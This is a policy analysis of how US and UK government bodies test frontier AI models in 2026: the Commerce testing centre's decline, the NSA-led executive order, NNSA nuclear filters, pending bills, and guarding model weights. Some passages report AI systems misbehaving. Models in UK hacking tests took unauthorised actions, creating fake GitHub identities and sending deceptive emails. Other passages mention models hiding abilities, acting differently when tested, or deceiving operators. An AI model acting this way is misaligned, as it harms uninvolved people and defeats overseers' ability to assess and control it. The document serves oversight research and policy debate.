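Anthropic's account is hard to reconcile with this. The company wrote on 30 June that the centre had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the centre thought that about the old safeguards, its work was an odd basis for banning the model. The centre may have tested them only after the ban, or it may have thought them strong in general but still worried about Amazon's technique. Officials may also have acted without waiting for its opinion.

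The centre could settle the question by publishing its results, but days before the ban officials had told it to stop publishing. That leaves the public to choose between the accounts of a company that wanted its product back and an official defending his department.

Unlike the officials at Y-12, who thought they had no power to act, the government had plenty of power over Anthropic in June 2026 and used it within a day. The failure was that nothing required the people using it to consult the government's own experts. A rule requiring the Commerce Secretary to get the centre's written assessment before restricting a model, and to explain any disagreement with it, might have fixed this, whereas giving the centre more power over companies would not have.

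The episode also made it harder for companies to refuse voluntary tests. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the procedure in the June order. Refusing a test is therefore riskier than it was in May. The threat may get the centre better access to models, but the centre has no say over when Kessler's bureau acts on it.

### A second departure and a move towards the White House

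Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A department official told Axios (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026) that his appointment had always been temporary. In April the department had announced him as the centre's "next Director", and its statement, as Mitchell quoted it, did not mention a time limit. Khanna wrote that the White House had reportedly ousted both Fall and Burns, but there is much less evidence that it ousted Fall.

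Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. The department said it expected to name a permanent director within weeks. It had not done so by 8 November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

The new name followed in the autumn. Trump prefers to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and by 30 September NIST's general page on AI was titled *Super intelligence* (NIST 2017). On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", and he put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy.

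Eight days later Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in *The Information* that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Lutnick had apparently contributed to it six months earlier by inviting both men to help manage the centre.

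The Associated Press described a looser arrangement in November. Two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP did not name the office or say whether the three officials had moved.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might now alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Trump has publicly favoured light regulation, and in September he asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing". An informal arrangement would also make interference hard to detect, because if a White House aide asked a tester to soften a finding about a model's hacking ability, there might be no written order for Congress or an inspector general to find.

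Others thought that working closer to the President could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The June episode partly supports this view. People in and around the White House made the important decisions, and they had little contact with the centre. An expert working in the White House has a better chance of being heard before the next letter is sent.

Both predictions could come true, because the centre could gain influence inside the government while the public learns less from it. This is quite likely with Cairncross as supervisor, because he helped to stop the centre's reports in June and they are unlikely to resume under him. The two White House offices may also be less united than the arrangement implies. Axios reported that Cairncross was already quarrelling with Bessent in June over how to respond to AI (*Inside the White House's AI power center*, 2026), so the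 centre may have joined one side of a dispute.

The arrangement also gives the staff two sets of bosses. The Commerce Department still employs them and controls their budget, while a White House office gives them informal direction. The Rudman panel made much the same complaint about the weapons laboratories in 1999. If the centre misses a dangerous ability in a new model, Lutnick and the White House could each blame the other.

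A law like the NNSA's would have given the centre only limited protection, because most of the pressure came from the White House rather than from other Commerce Department officials, and Lutnick went along with it. Bills in Congress to establish the centre in law could make it harder to abolish and give it steadier funding. To protect its findings, they would also have to specify what it must publish and who may delay publication.

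### Why Britain's institute has more influence

The UK AI Security Institute does similar work. Like the American centre, it is part of a government department and cannot make a company change a model or delay a release, but it appears to have more influence within its own government. The two bodies have an agreement to share research and testing.

| | US centre | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Funding in 2026 | About $15 million, including part of a loan | Almost six times as much |
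| Staff | Small | More than three times as many |
| Power over companies | None | None |
| Flaws credited to it in the documents released with Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6 | None | Several |
| Published findings | Halted in June, apart from some on Chinese models | American and Chinese models |
| Leadership | NIST's head is acting director | Interim director from the intelligence agency GCHQ |

Most of these comparisons come from Transformer. The Associated Press (AP) put the American budget at one-eighth of the British one, which roughly matches Transformer's figure if the AP left out the loan.

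Money is part of the explanation, because a larger staff can test more models and spend longer trying to break each one. The documents that Anthropic and OpenAI published with their new models list several weaknesses that the British institute found but none from the American centre, although it may have reported some privately.

Access to models probably explains less, because the American centre has been able to get it, at least from the leading companies. The joint report on Kimi K3 compared it with American models that the testers had run with their safeguards turned off, which outsiders cannot normally do. Anthropic had both governments test Fable's safeguards before the release.

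Publishing results seems to matter more. In the spring the British institute, UK AISI, reported that an early version of Mythos had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The exercise would take a human expert about 20 hours. In July the institute published results for two leading Chinese models that anyone can download. Ministers, banks and journalists can cite published findings, which makes them harder for officials to ignore.

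On the day Fable was released, one of the institute's team leaders also announced that his testers had made progress towards getting around the model's safeguards, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. It is unclear whether this influenced the American ban three days later. Unlike their American counterparts, the British government's testers could discuss a new American model in public that week.

The institute's staff also have unusually good connections in government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. Its interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, which intercepts foreign communications, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. US security agencies were competing with the Commerce Department for control of AI testing. British intelligence agencies have less reason to want their own testing body, because a former intelligence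 official runs the institute.

Leung's second job is close to dual-hatting, and it brings the institute near to the head of government, much as the White House arrangement does for the American centre. The British institute looks healthier mainly because it still publishes and has enough money to do its own work. Closeness to political leaders evidently doesn't by itself stop a testing body from publishing. The lack of a permanent director can't alone explain the American centre's weakness either, since the British institute has also been working under an interim director.

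Britain also has less at stake because most of the leading models come from American companies. A bad result from the institute is therefore less likely to embarrass a British minister or hurt a big British employer. An American tester would face more pressure even with the same budget and the same allies in government. The British institute has not yet had to resist a prime minister who wanted to suppress a result, and it has no more legal protection than the American centre had in April.

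## AI testing inside the NSA and the nuclear weapons agency

In 2026, as the Commerce Department's testing centre lost influence, President Trump gave part of its work to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks. The NSA is part of the Defense Department and was one of the Rudman panel's models for the NNSA. In July, two members of Congress similarly proposed having the NNSA test AI models for nuclear dangers.

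Both agencies already have cleared experts, secure computers and large budgets. But they want to use the models they would be testing, and the public sees little of their work.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed the order on 2 June, two months after Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) assigns the work jointly to the Treasury, the NSA and the Homeland Security Department's cybersecurity agency, CISA. They must consult the Commerce Department, which a May draft had left off the list, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

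1. **The agencies build a secret test of hacking ability.** They share the results with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
2. **The NSA's director sets a threshold.** A model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model". The director must consult several officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, but has the final say.
3. **A developer asks whether its model is covered.** It can do this while the model is still in development.
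4. **The government gets access to the model for up to 30 days.** The May draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, BGR reported.
5. **The developer releases the model to "trusted partners".** The developer and the government choose them together. A bank or a power company might use the model to find flaws in its own software before criminals do.

The order sets out no procedure for handling a model that alarms the testers, and it rules out a compulsory licence. Officials would have to either ask the developer to wait or use another law, as the Commerce Department did when it restricted Anthropic's models ten days after the order.

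The threshold also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone grow a dangerous virus but was bad at breaking into computers would not reach it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear how agencies will pay for the new work.

### One official as author and judge

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The order is a little less clear, because the "such a determination" it assigns to the director could refer to the threshold, individual models or both. In practice the director probably controls both, since only people who know the secret threshold can apply it.

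Naval Reactors combines the two jobs successfully, but its engineers find out when a reactor part fails. If the NSA set its threshold too high, a dangerous model would go unexamined, and the agency might not learn of the mistake until someone misused the model.

The Federation wants the Defense Department to appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres work mainly for the government, don't depend on AI companies for money, and already have secure buildings and cleared staff. The agencies would still make the final decision.

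This would protect the tests from company pressure better than from the NSA's own mistakes. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already has contracts with them. An assessor who thought the threshold was badly wrong would have to say so to a major customer. At the nuclear weapons sites, outside inspectors had been stricter than the NNSA's own offices. Letting the assessors also report to Congress would help.

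The Federation concedes that another layer of review would take time and money. Thirty days is already short for finding out what a new model can do. A faster and cheaper option would be for the assessors to check the NSA's test and threshold a few times a year and leave the review of individual models to the agencies.

There is a good case for keeping the test itself secret, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold. A secret test can also use the NSA's own secret methods of breaking into computers, which a public test would have to leave out. Speed also favors the order's design, because a small group of cleared officials can examine a model in weeks, while a public rule-making might take longer than the model stays in use.

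Those reasons don't justify secrecy about who counts as a trusted partner. Early access to a leading model is valuable to a business, and the Federation wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish the criteria for getting it.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline and went through it with AI companies at the White House three days later. They do not plan to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order classifies the test and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

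According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models (those whose developers keep the weights to themselves) that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs.

"Employees" would also have limited access to the models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took the word to mean the developers' own staff. If so, a company could not freely use its new model internally while the government examined it, which would close a gap in many earlier proposals.

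Nolan also reported that companies should submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and that officials from several agencies will review them together. Joint reviews could make it unclear who is responsible for a missed danger.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. A voluntary scheme indeed cannot make a Chinese company submit anything. But the exclusion also affects American developers of open models. They fear that customers will prefer models the government has reviewed, and some don't know whether they may volunteer theirs.

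Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was also unclear whether any foreign governments could be trusted partners. This matters to Britain's testing institute, which depends on early access to American models.

In August five senators asked the administration for an unclassified account of its standards, with a classified annex if necessary (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). A coalition asked Trump to publish the framework, but accepted that he might have legitimate reasons to withhold some parts (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). That is a sensible compromise, because a hacker would gain little from knowing who makes the decision or how a company can challenge it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many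 Open Questions* (2026).

### How voluntary the reviews are

The government was influencing releases before the framework existed. In June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI first released the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. On 8 July the administration cleared a broad release.

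The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the reviews are voluntary "in name only". The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion.

That description seems fair for the leading American companies. OpenAI had no legal duty to agree, but it received the request about two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models. A formal licensing law could at least give a company a deadline, written reasons and a right to appeal, whereas the June order expressly creates no rights enforceable in court.

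### The NNSA's nuclear filter

The NNSA's work with AI companies began earlier and has a narrower purpose. In 2024, its specialists started testing whether Anthropic's Claude models would reveal information useful for making a nuclear bomb. Defense Daily's *NNSA Teams Up With AI Company on Tool* reported that the agency and its laboratories then helped Anthropic build a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories.

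This classifier separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. A student asking how a reactor makes electricity should get an answer, but someone asking how to shape plutonium for a warhead should not. A list of banned terms would work badly because the two questions may share many of the same words.

Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier was 96 percent accurate in preliminary tests. That is promising, but it gives only a rough idea of how well the classifier would catch real bomb-makers, who are extremely rare and would try to disguise their questions.

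The partnership makes good use of both sides, because the NNSA knows which facts are dangerous but can't publish a list of them, and the company can build a filter into its product and watch how people use it. The arrangement required the company's cooperation but no new agency or legal power.

### The ATOMIC Act

On 27 July, Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to put this kind of testing into law: H.R. 9965, the AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment (ATOMIC) Act. *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a seven-year programme in which the national laboratories would test advanced models for nuclear risks and develop ways to contain them. Developers would provide access and technical information. Congress would get a report within a year and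 annual updates after that.

According to the Deseret News, the bill defines an "AI nuclear incident" as any of these events:

- An AI system gives help that is likely to serve someone who is unlawfully seeking a nuclear weapon or nuclear material.
- It generates restricted data, the legal category for secrets about nuclear weapons and the material in them.
- People lose control of nuclear weapons, material or facilities.
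- A foreign terrorist organisation or adversary gains unauthorised access to such a system, or interferes with it.
- An AI system schemes, for example by deceiving its operators, in a matter involving nuclear weapons, material or facilities.

Jacobs's office says the bill covers developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. The Deseret News says it also covers those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The newspaper gives this figure as a rate per second, but such thresholds normally count all the operations in training. The newspaper expects the bill to cover OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta.

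A small company could escape both tests by adapting someone else's model. Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, argued that testing the big developers would in effect test smaller ones, because many small companies train their models on existing AI. This is only partly convincing, because a copy may lack the original's safeguards and so could answer a question that the original refused.

### "Through the Secretary of Energy"

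The official title of the bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), directs the NNSA "through the Secretary of Energy" to establish the programme, which gives the task to the subordinate and has the superior pass it on. Usually the superior is responsible and the subordinate does the work. Trump's June order, for example, gives tasks to the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Defense Secretary) "through" the NSA's director.

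The sponsors' announcement doesn't explain the phrase, and describes the programme simply as the Energy Department's. The wording may reflect the 1999 law, which lets only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary direct the NNSA's Administrator. Another possible reason is that the Administrator controls the three weapons laboratories, but only the Secretary can also call on the department's others, such as Argonne.

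Neither reason establishes who would be responsible if the programme missed a danger. The Administrator could argue that the Secretary controlled it, and the Secretary could reply that Congress gave it to the NNSA.

Similar trouble could arise if a foreign government hacked an AI system during testing. The NNSA's staff might discover the breach, but counterintelligence answers to the Secretary of Energy. Such a division of responsibility helped keep Secretary Samuel Bodman from learning about the theft of the personnel file until 2006. Congress should name the official who must report an incident and set a deadline for the report.

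Senator Josh Hawley's earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), assigns responsibility more simply and is much tougher on companies. It would put the Secretary in charge of a testing programme and ban developers from releasing advanced models unless they took part.

| | June order | ATOMIC Act | Hawley bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main testers | NSA and other agencies | NNSA and national laboratories | Energy Department |
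| Dangers | Hacking | Nuclear | Broad, including loss of control |
| Company's duty | None | Provide access and information | Take part, and hand over weights on request |
| Penalty for refusing | None | None in the sponsors' summary | At least $1 million a day |
| Reports to Congress | None required | Yearly | Yearly |

Caprio presents the ATOMIC Act as research that comes before any decision about regulation. That makes it easier to pass than Hawley's bill, but it also means a worrying result might lead only to a paragraph in the next annual report.

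### Testing a product the agency wants to use

The NNSA has its own plans for AI. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a government-wide effort to speed up science with AI. A week later the agency invited AI developers and others to suggest long-term collaborations. Its goals include "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines" (NNSA, 2025). In July, the week before Maloy introduced her bill, the White House announced plans to invest $5 billion in the mission (ExchangeMonitor, *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee*, 2026).

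The NNSA would therefore be testing models from companies it hopes to work with for years. This conflict of interest is milder than the Atomic Energy Commission's, because the NNSA would be using the companies' products rather than promoting their industry. A customer can be a demanding inspector when it has good reason to care about the product's safety, as the Navy does with its reactors. Weapons designers would likewise want to know if a model invented results or leaked secrets.

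But that interest weakens once the agency depends on the model. Suppose warhead designers have built a year's work around a company's model, and the testers then find that its next version gives dangerous help to outsiders. The Administrator would have to choose between publicising the problem and protecting a partnership the warhead schedule relies on. Bill Richardson raised the same worry about weapons managers in 1999.

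The NSA has a similar conflict. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memo telling national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The NSA might also want an excellent hacking model for its own spying. If it used the model to find a flaw in widely used software, it would have a reason to keep the flaw secret instead of getting it fixed. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but outsiders can't tell how strict those limits are without seeing the framework.

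The bias could also run against a company. The NSA's parent department has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. If the NSA produced a harsh finding about an Anthropic model, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it reflected a real danger or retaliation.

Representative Lori Trahan told Nolan that AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". But civilian status didn't protect the Commerce Department's centre from the halt on its reports. Keeping the testers separate from the staff who buy and use the models, and letting someone outside the agency see the results, would be a more reliable safeguard. The ATOMIC Act's yearly reports would do some of this.

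### How far nuclear expertise carries over

Nuclear weapons are an unusually good subject for government tests of AI models. Much of the essential knowledge came from secret government work, so weapons scientists can recognise when a model has supplied information that a bomb-maker would lack. A bomb-maker would also need uranium or plutonium, which is hard to get even with perfect instructions.

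Hacking is different from nuclear weapons because much of the knowledge is public and a model can carry out the attack itself. The NSA is better qualified to test for it. Biology lies somewhere between the two. The national laboratories employ biologists, but universities and companies do much of the relevant research, and a virus can be easier to obtain than plutonium.

Nuclear expertise probably helps least with loss of control, when an AI system acts against its operators' wishes. Testers need to know whether a model hides what it can do or behaves differently when it detects a test, and warhead designers have no special training in this. The ATOMIC Act covers scheming only in nuclear matters, while Hawley's bill would have the Energy Department study the wider problem.

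The laboratories' experience with isolated computers is more widely useful. In July the British institute found that two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during hacking tests, Nolan reported. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off some of their safeguards.

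An isolated network would have stopped those emails but made the test less realistic. The testers would have needed to build a convincing imitation of the internet, which takes software skills that weapons laboratories don't necessarily have.

It makes sense to leave nuclear questions to the NNSA and hacking to the NSA, but somebody still has to test for the other dangers and put the results together. A model might look acceptable to each agency and still be dangerous if it combined moderate hacking skill with a tendency to deceive its operators. The taskforce led by the Commerce Department's centre could do this, but the centre has no power to make other departments share their findings.

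## Holding AI model weights in government custody

Government testers can question a model without having a copy of its weights. The developer can keep the weights on its own computers and give testers an interface for sending questions and receiving answers, or testers can work at the developer's offices. But if the NNSA wanted to test a new model with secret questions about warhead design, it might want the weights on its own machines, and it would then have to protect them from theft.

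### What testers can learn without the weights

Testers can use an ordinary interface to find out whether a model with its safeguards off can plan a cyberattack or explain how to make a virus more dangerous. An ordinary interface is less useful for finding abilities that the model has but doesn't show. To find those, testers want white-box access, which lets them see and change the model's internal calculations. If a model did suspiciously badly at chemistry, for example, they could retrain it to see whether the ability came back. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that white-box access allows the most accurate evaluations.

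A developer can give testers white-box access without handing over the weights, either through a special interface to the model on its own servers or by letting them work on site. The Federation of American Scientists' memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger version of the Commerce Department's testing centre. It argues that some tests need full access to the weights, so the government must host the model. That conclusion holds only if the developer can't or won't offer such an interface.

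The case for custody is stronger when the test itself is secret. If NNSA scientists put a question about warhead design to a model on a company's server, the question and the answer pass through machines that may not be cleared for nuclear secrets. A government copy also lets testers repeat an old test with better methods and keep using the model if the company and the government have a dispute, as Anthropic and the Pentagon did in 2026.

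| Arrangement | What testers can do | What a thief could get |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | Ask questions and score the answers | Answers to train an imitation on |
| White-box interface | Also retrain the model and study its inner workings | Data that could help reconstruct parts of the model, or even the weights |
| Work at the developer's site | The same, under the developer's eye | Know-how that visitors see or overhear |
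| Government custody | All of this, with secret questions and no developer watching | The complete model |

In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" attempts to distill American models, which means training another model on their answers (Kelley 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). Know-how can leak even more easily. A brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can pass on some techniques, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026).

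Stealing the weights is still much worse, because the thief gets the original model rather than an imitation. An earlier study by the same organisation, RAND (2024), cited a reported cost of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4, and estimated that someone who had a model's weights could run the model for less than a cent per thousand words.

### Five levels of security

RAND's 2024 study listed 38 ways to steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and breaking in with guns. It also defined five security levels, based on which attackers a system could probably stop. Each level adds measures to those of the level below. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed draft requirements for the top level, and is the source of the last example in the table.

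| Level | Attacks the system can probably stop | Example of an added measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Logins that need more than a password |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Weights only on servers, with a record of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading spy agencies | A hardware cap on how fast data can leave |
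| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection |

The bandwidth cap at SL4 works because weights are much larger than a model's answers. RAND expected a leading model's weights to take up terabytes, whereas a written answer takes up a few kilobytes. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy one terabyte in under 15 minutes. If the hardware allowed only one megabit per second, the same theft would take about three months, but testers could still read the model's answers as usual.

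The SL5 draft assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It would put the weights in a sealed part of an isolated network, inside a building that follows the rules for rooms where officials handle intelligence secrets. Two people would have to approve each critical operation. Nobody can fully meet this standard with equipment now on sale, because current AI chips lack some of the protections it requires. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

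The government has an advantage in vetting people. Thiergart and colleagues think private companies can only approximate the government's clearance system and may need government help. But weights aren't automatically safe in a government building. RAND points out that several American intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

Even a well-guarded government copy adds some risk, because a thief has to succeed at only one site. Suppose, for illustration, that the company's copy has a 5 percent chance of being stolen in a given year. If the government's copy has the same chance and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one is stolen rises to nearly 10 percent. If the government's copy has only a 1 percent chance, the total is about 6 percent. The added risk therefore depends heavily on how secure the government's site is. A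 short loan, after which the tester deletes the copy, would reduce the risk further.

### What a secure testing centre would cost

The Federation of American Scientists estimated that its enlarged centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The yearly figure, which covers the whole centre, including 80 to 150 technical staff, is roughly four to ten times what the Commerce Department's centre had in 2026.

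The secure computing cluster would be fairly small. The memo suggests that 128 to 512 advanced chips might be enough, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its models. The cluster would be built to SL5 and have no outside connection. The centre would run less sensitive tests on the Energy Department's computers.

The estimate may be too low, because it uses 2025 figures and the later SL5 draft calls for chips with protections that manufacturers don't yet offer. Money also wouldn't solve every problem. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a summary of the memo by the think tank IAPS, adds that the Commerce Department cannot originate top-secret work of this kind and would need access to Energy or Defense Department facilities.

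The memo accepts that the centre would need a secure enough cluster to hold weights without an unacceptable risk of theft. That rule is sensible, and for now it favours using interfaces and on-site work for most tests, with custody only where the questions are classified and a laboratory already has an isolated network for the tests.

### The 2025 SharePoint breach

An isolated network matters partly because a security agency's everyday computers can be as exposed as anyone else's. Cyber Daily quoted an Energy Department spokesman as saying that on 18 July 2025 hackers began using a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, against the department, "including the NNSA". Salem reported in *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* that the agency was one of hundreds of victims. Microsoft said three Chinese groups had been exploiting SharePoint since as early as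 7 July.

Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) cites an unnamed person with knowledge of the matter, who said the NNSA had no known loss of sensitive or classified information. The hackers may still have copied ordinary files. The spokesman said the attack affected only a small number of systems, partly because the department mostly used Microsoft's cloud service.

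The NNSA's separate legal status did little to keep its office computing apart from the Energy Department's. Both used the same commercial software, and a flaw in it exposed both, although this doesn't prove that they shared servers.

A tester's office computers might well hold delivery dates, floor plans and the names of people with access, even though no sensible tester would keep the weights themselves on a document-sharing site. These details would help someone plan a theft or decide whom to bribe. The list of cleared workers that a hacker took from the NNSA in 2005 was this kind of information.

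### Guidance on protecting weights

In November 2025 Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a bill to have the NSA write security guidance for advanced AI. U.S. Congress' *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) calls for procedures to protect weights, vet staff, control network access and guard against spying. The NSA would have to consult AI developers and visit their facilities. It would report to the congressional intelligence committees within six months and again within a year, and the second report would need a public version.

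Congress put the bill's central idea into law a month later. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) requires the NSA to publish guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states. But the section sets no deadline, doesn't mention weights or vetting, and lets the NSA's director decide whether to classify the guidance. The Young-Kelly bill would therefore mainly add detail, deadlines and some openness. A government tester could ignore the guidance under either text, because it is only advice.

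### Reporting a theft

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make the theft of model weights a reportable incident. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026 with sponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena reported in mid-September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), that no AI bill that a committee approved that summer had yet reached the House floor.

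The bill's list of "critical safety incidents" includes accessing, altering or copying out a model's weights without authorisation. A developer must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that this has happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell the police within 24 hours. A company that fails to report risks a fine of up to $1 million a day. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the theft of a smaller but still dangerous model might not count.

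### If someone copies a tester's weights

Suppose the FRONTIER Act has become law, and a company lends the weights of an unreleased model to the Commerce Department's testing centre. On Monday, an analyst finds in the logs that someone copied the weights over the weekend.

The centre is an ordinary office, so its director would report a theft to the head of NIST, who would tell the Commerce Secretary. The department's computing and security chiefs could also require answers from the centre directly. But the bill would require the developer, not a government tester, to report the theft. The developer's 72-hour reporting period would start only when it had good reason to believe that a theft had occurred, so the period might never start if the centre didn't tell it. Federal agencies have general duties to report computer breaches, but a prudent company would also write a deadline for notifying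 it into the loan agreement.

The company's report would then go to an under secretary in the same department that lost the weights. The bill partly makes up for this by letting state attorneys general sign up for such reports, so someone outside the department might notice if the department did nothing.

Shutting down access should be quick. The director, the head of NIST or the Secretary could order staff to disconnect the machines, as could the department's computing chief if the Secretary had delegated that power. None of them could get the stolen copy back. The bill lets the Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but the order would restrict the developer's use of the model, not the thief's.

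The FBI would probably investigate the theft, while the department's security staff worked out how it happened. The inspector general could examine whether officials had handled the theft properly.

If Congress had made the centre semi-autonomous, with a law copied from the NNSA's, the analyst would tell the centre's own security chief, who would tell its administrator. The law might not even require these reports, because the NNSA's reporting rule covers only classified information, and a company's weights can be secret without being classified. Nobody would have to tell the Secretary, who might first hear of the theft from the company, or not hear of it until months later, as happened in 2005.

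The department's computing chief could no longer order the centre's staff to disconnect anything. Only the centre's own managers, the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary could do that. A decisive administrator could act as fast as the director of an ordinary office, but one might hesitate, perhaps because a shutdown would delay a test the White House was waiting for. The two officials who could overrule the administrator might not yet know about the theft.

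The investigation would also be harder to organise, because the administrator would control ordinary security but not counterintelligence. On Monday nobody would know whether the thief was a foreign spy, a criminal or a member of staff, so it would be unclear whose case it was. The FBI and the inspector general would keep the same jobs.

Congress could remove most of these difficulties with a few sentences of law. It could require the tester to tell both the Secretary and the company within 12 hours, and name one official to lead the inquiry until the FBI takes over. It could also let the security officer on duty disconnect the machines without asking anyone. False alarms would sometimes interrupt a test, but stopping a thief who might be about to copy a second model is worth losing a day of testing.

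## Competing designs for an AI oversight agency

Congress could combine a deadline for reporting stolen weights with a testing office anywhere in the government. People disagree much more about where to put that office and whether it should be able to stop a company. By December 2026, members of Congress and others had proposed several alternatives: keeping the office in the Commerce Department, moving it to another department, letting the industry police itself under supervision, or creating a new commission or cabinet department. None had become law. Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

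### Writing the testing centre into law

The most modest plan, Representative Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, has broad support. A House committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would give the Commerce Department's testing centre a legal basis, rename it again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year through 2032. Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

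Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. According to Transformer, a House rule stopped the committee from going above $20 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with that funding the centre could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

The bill also requires a study of whether the centre should leave NIST, either to join another Commerce Department office or to become a standalone agency within the department. The standalone agency would have roughly the same position in Commerce as the NNSA has in the Energy Department.

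Naval Reactors is the best nuclear precedent for this bill. In 1984 Congress wrote the programme's charter into law, which protected an organisation that already worked well. The testing centre also has staff worth keeping. The NNSA is a precedent against relying on a charter, because it had a detailed one and still spent seven years arguing with the Department of Energy over what it meant. A law that only confirms the centre's present duties also wouldn't require the White House to consult the centre before shutting down another model.

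### A Commerce office that licenses auditors

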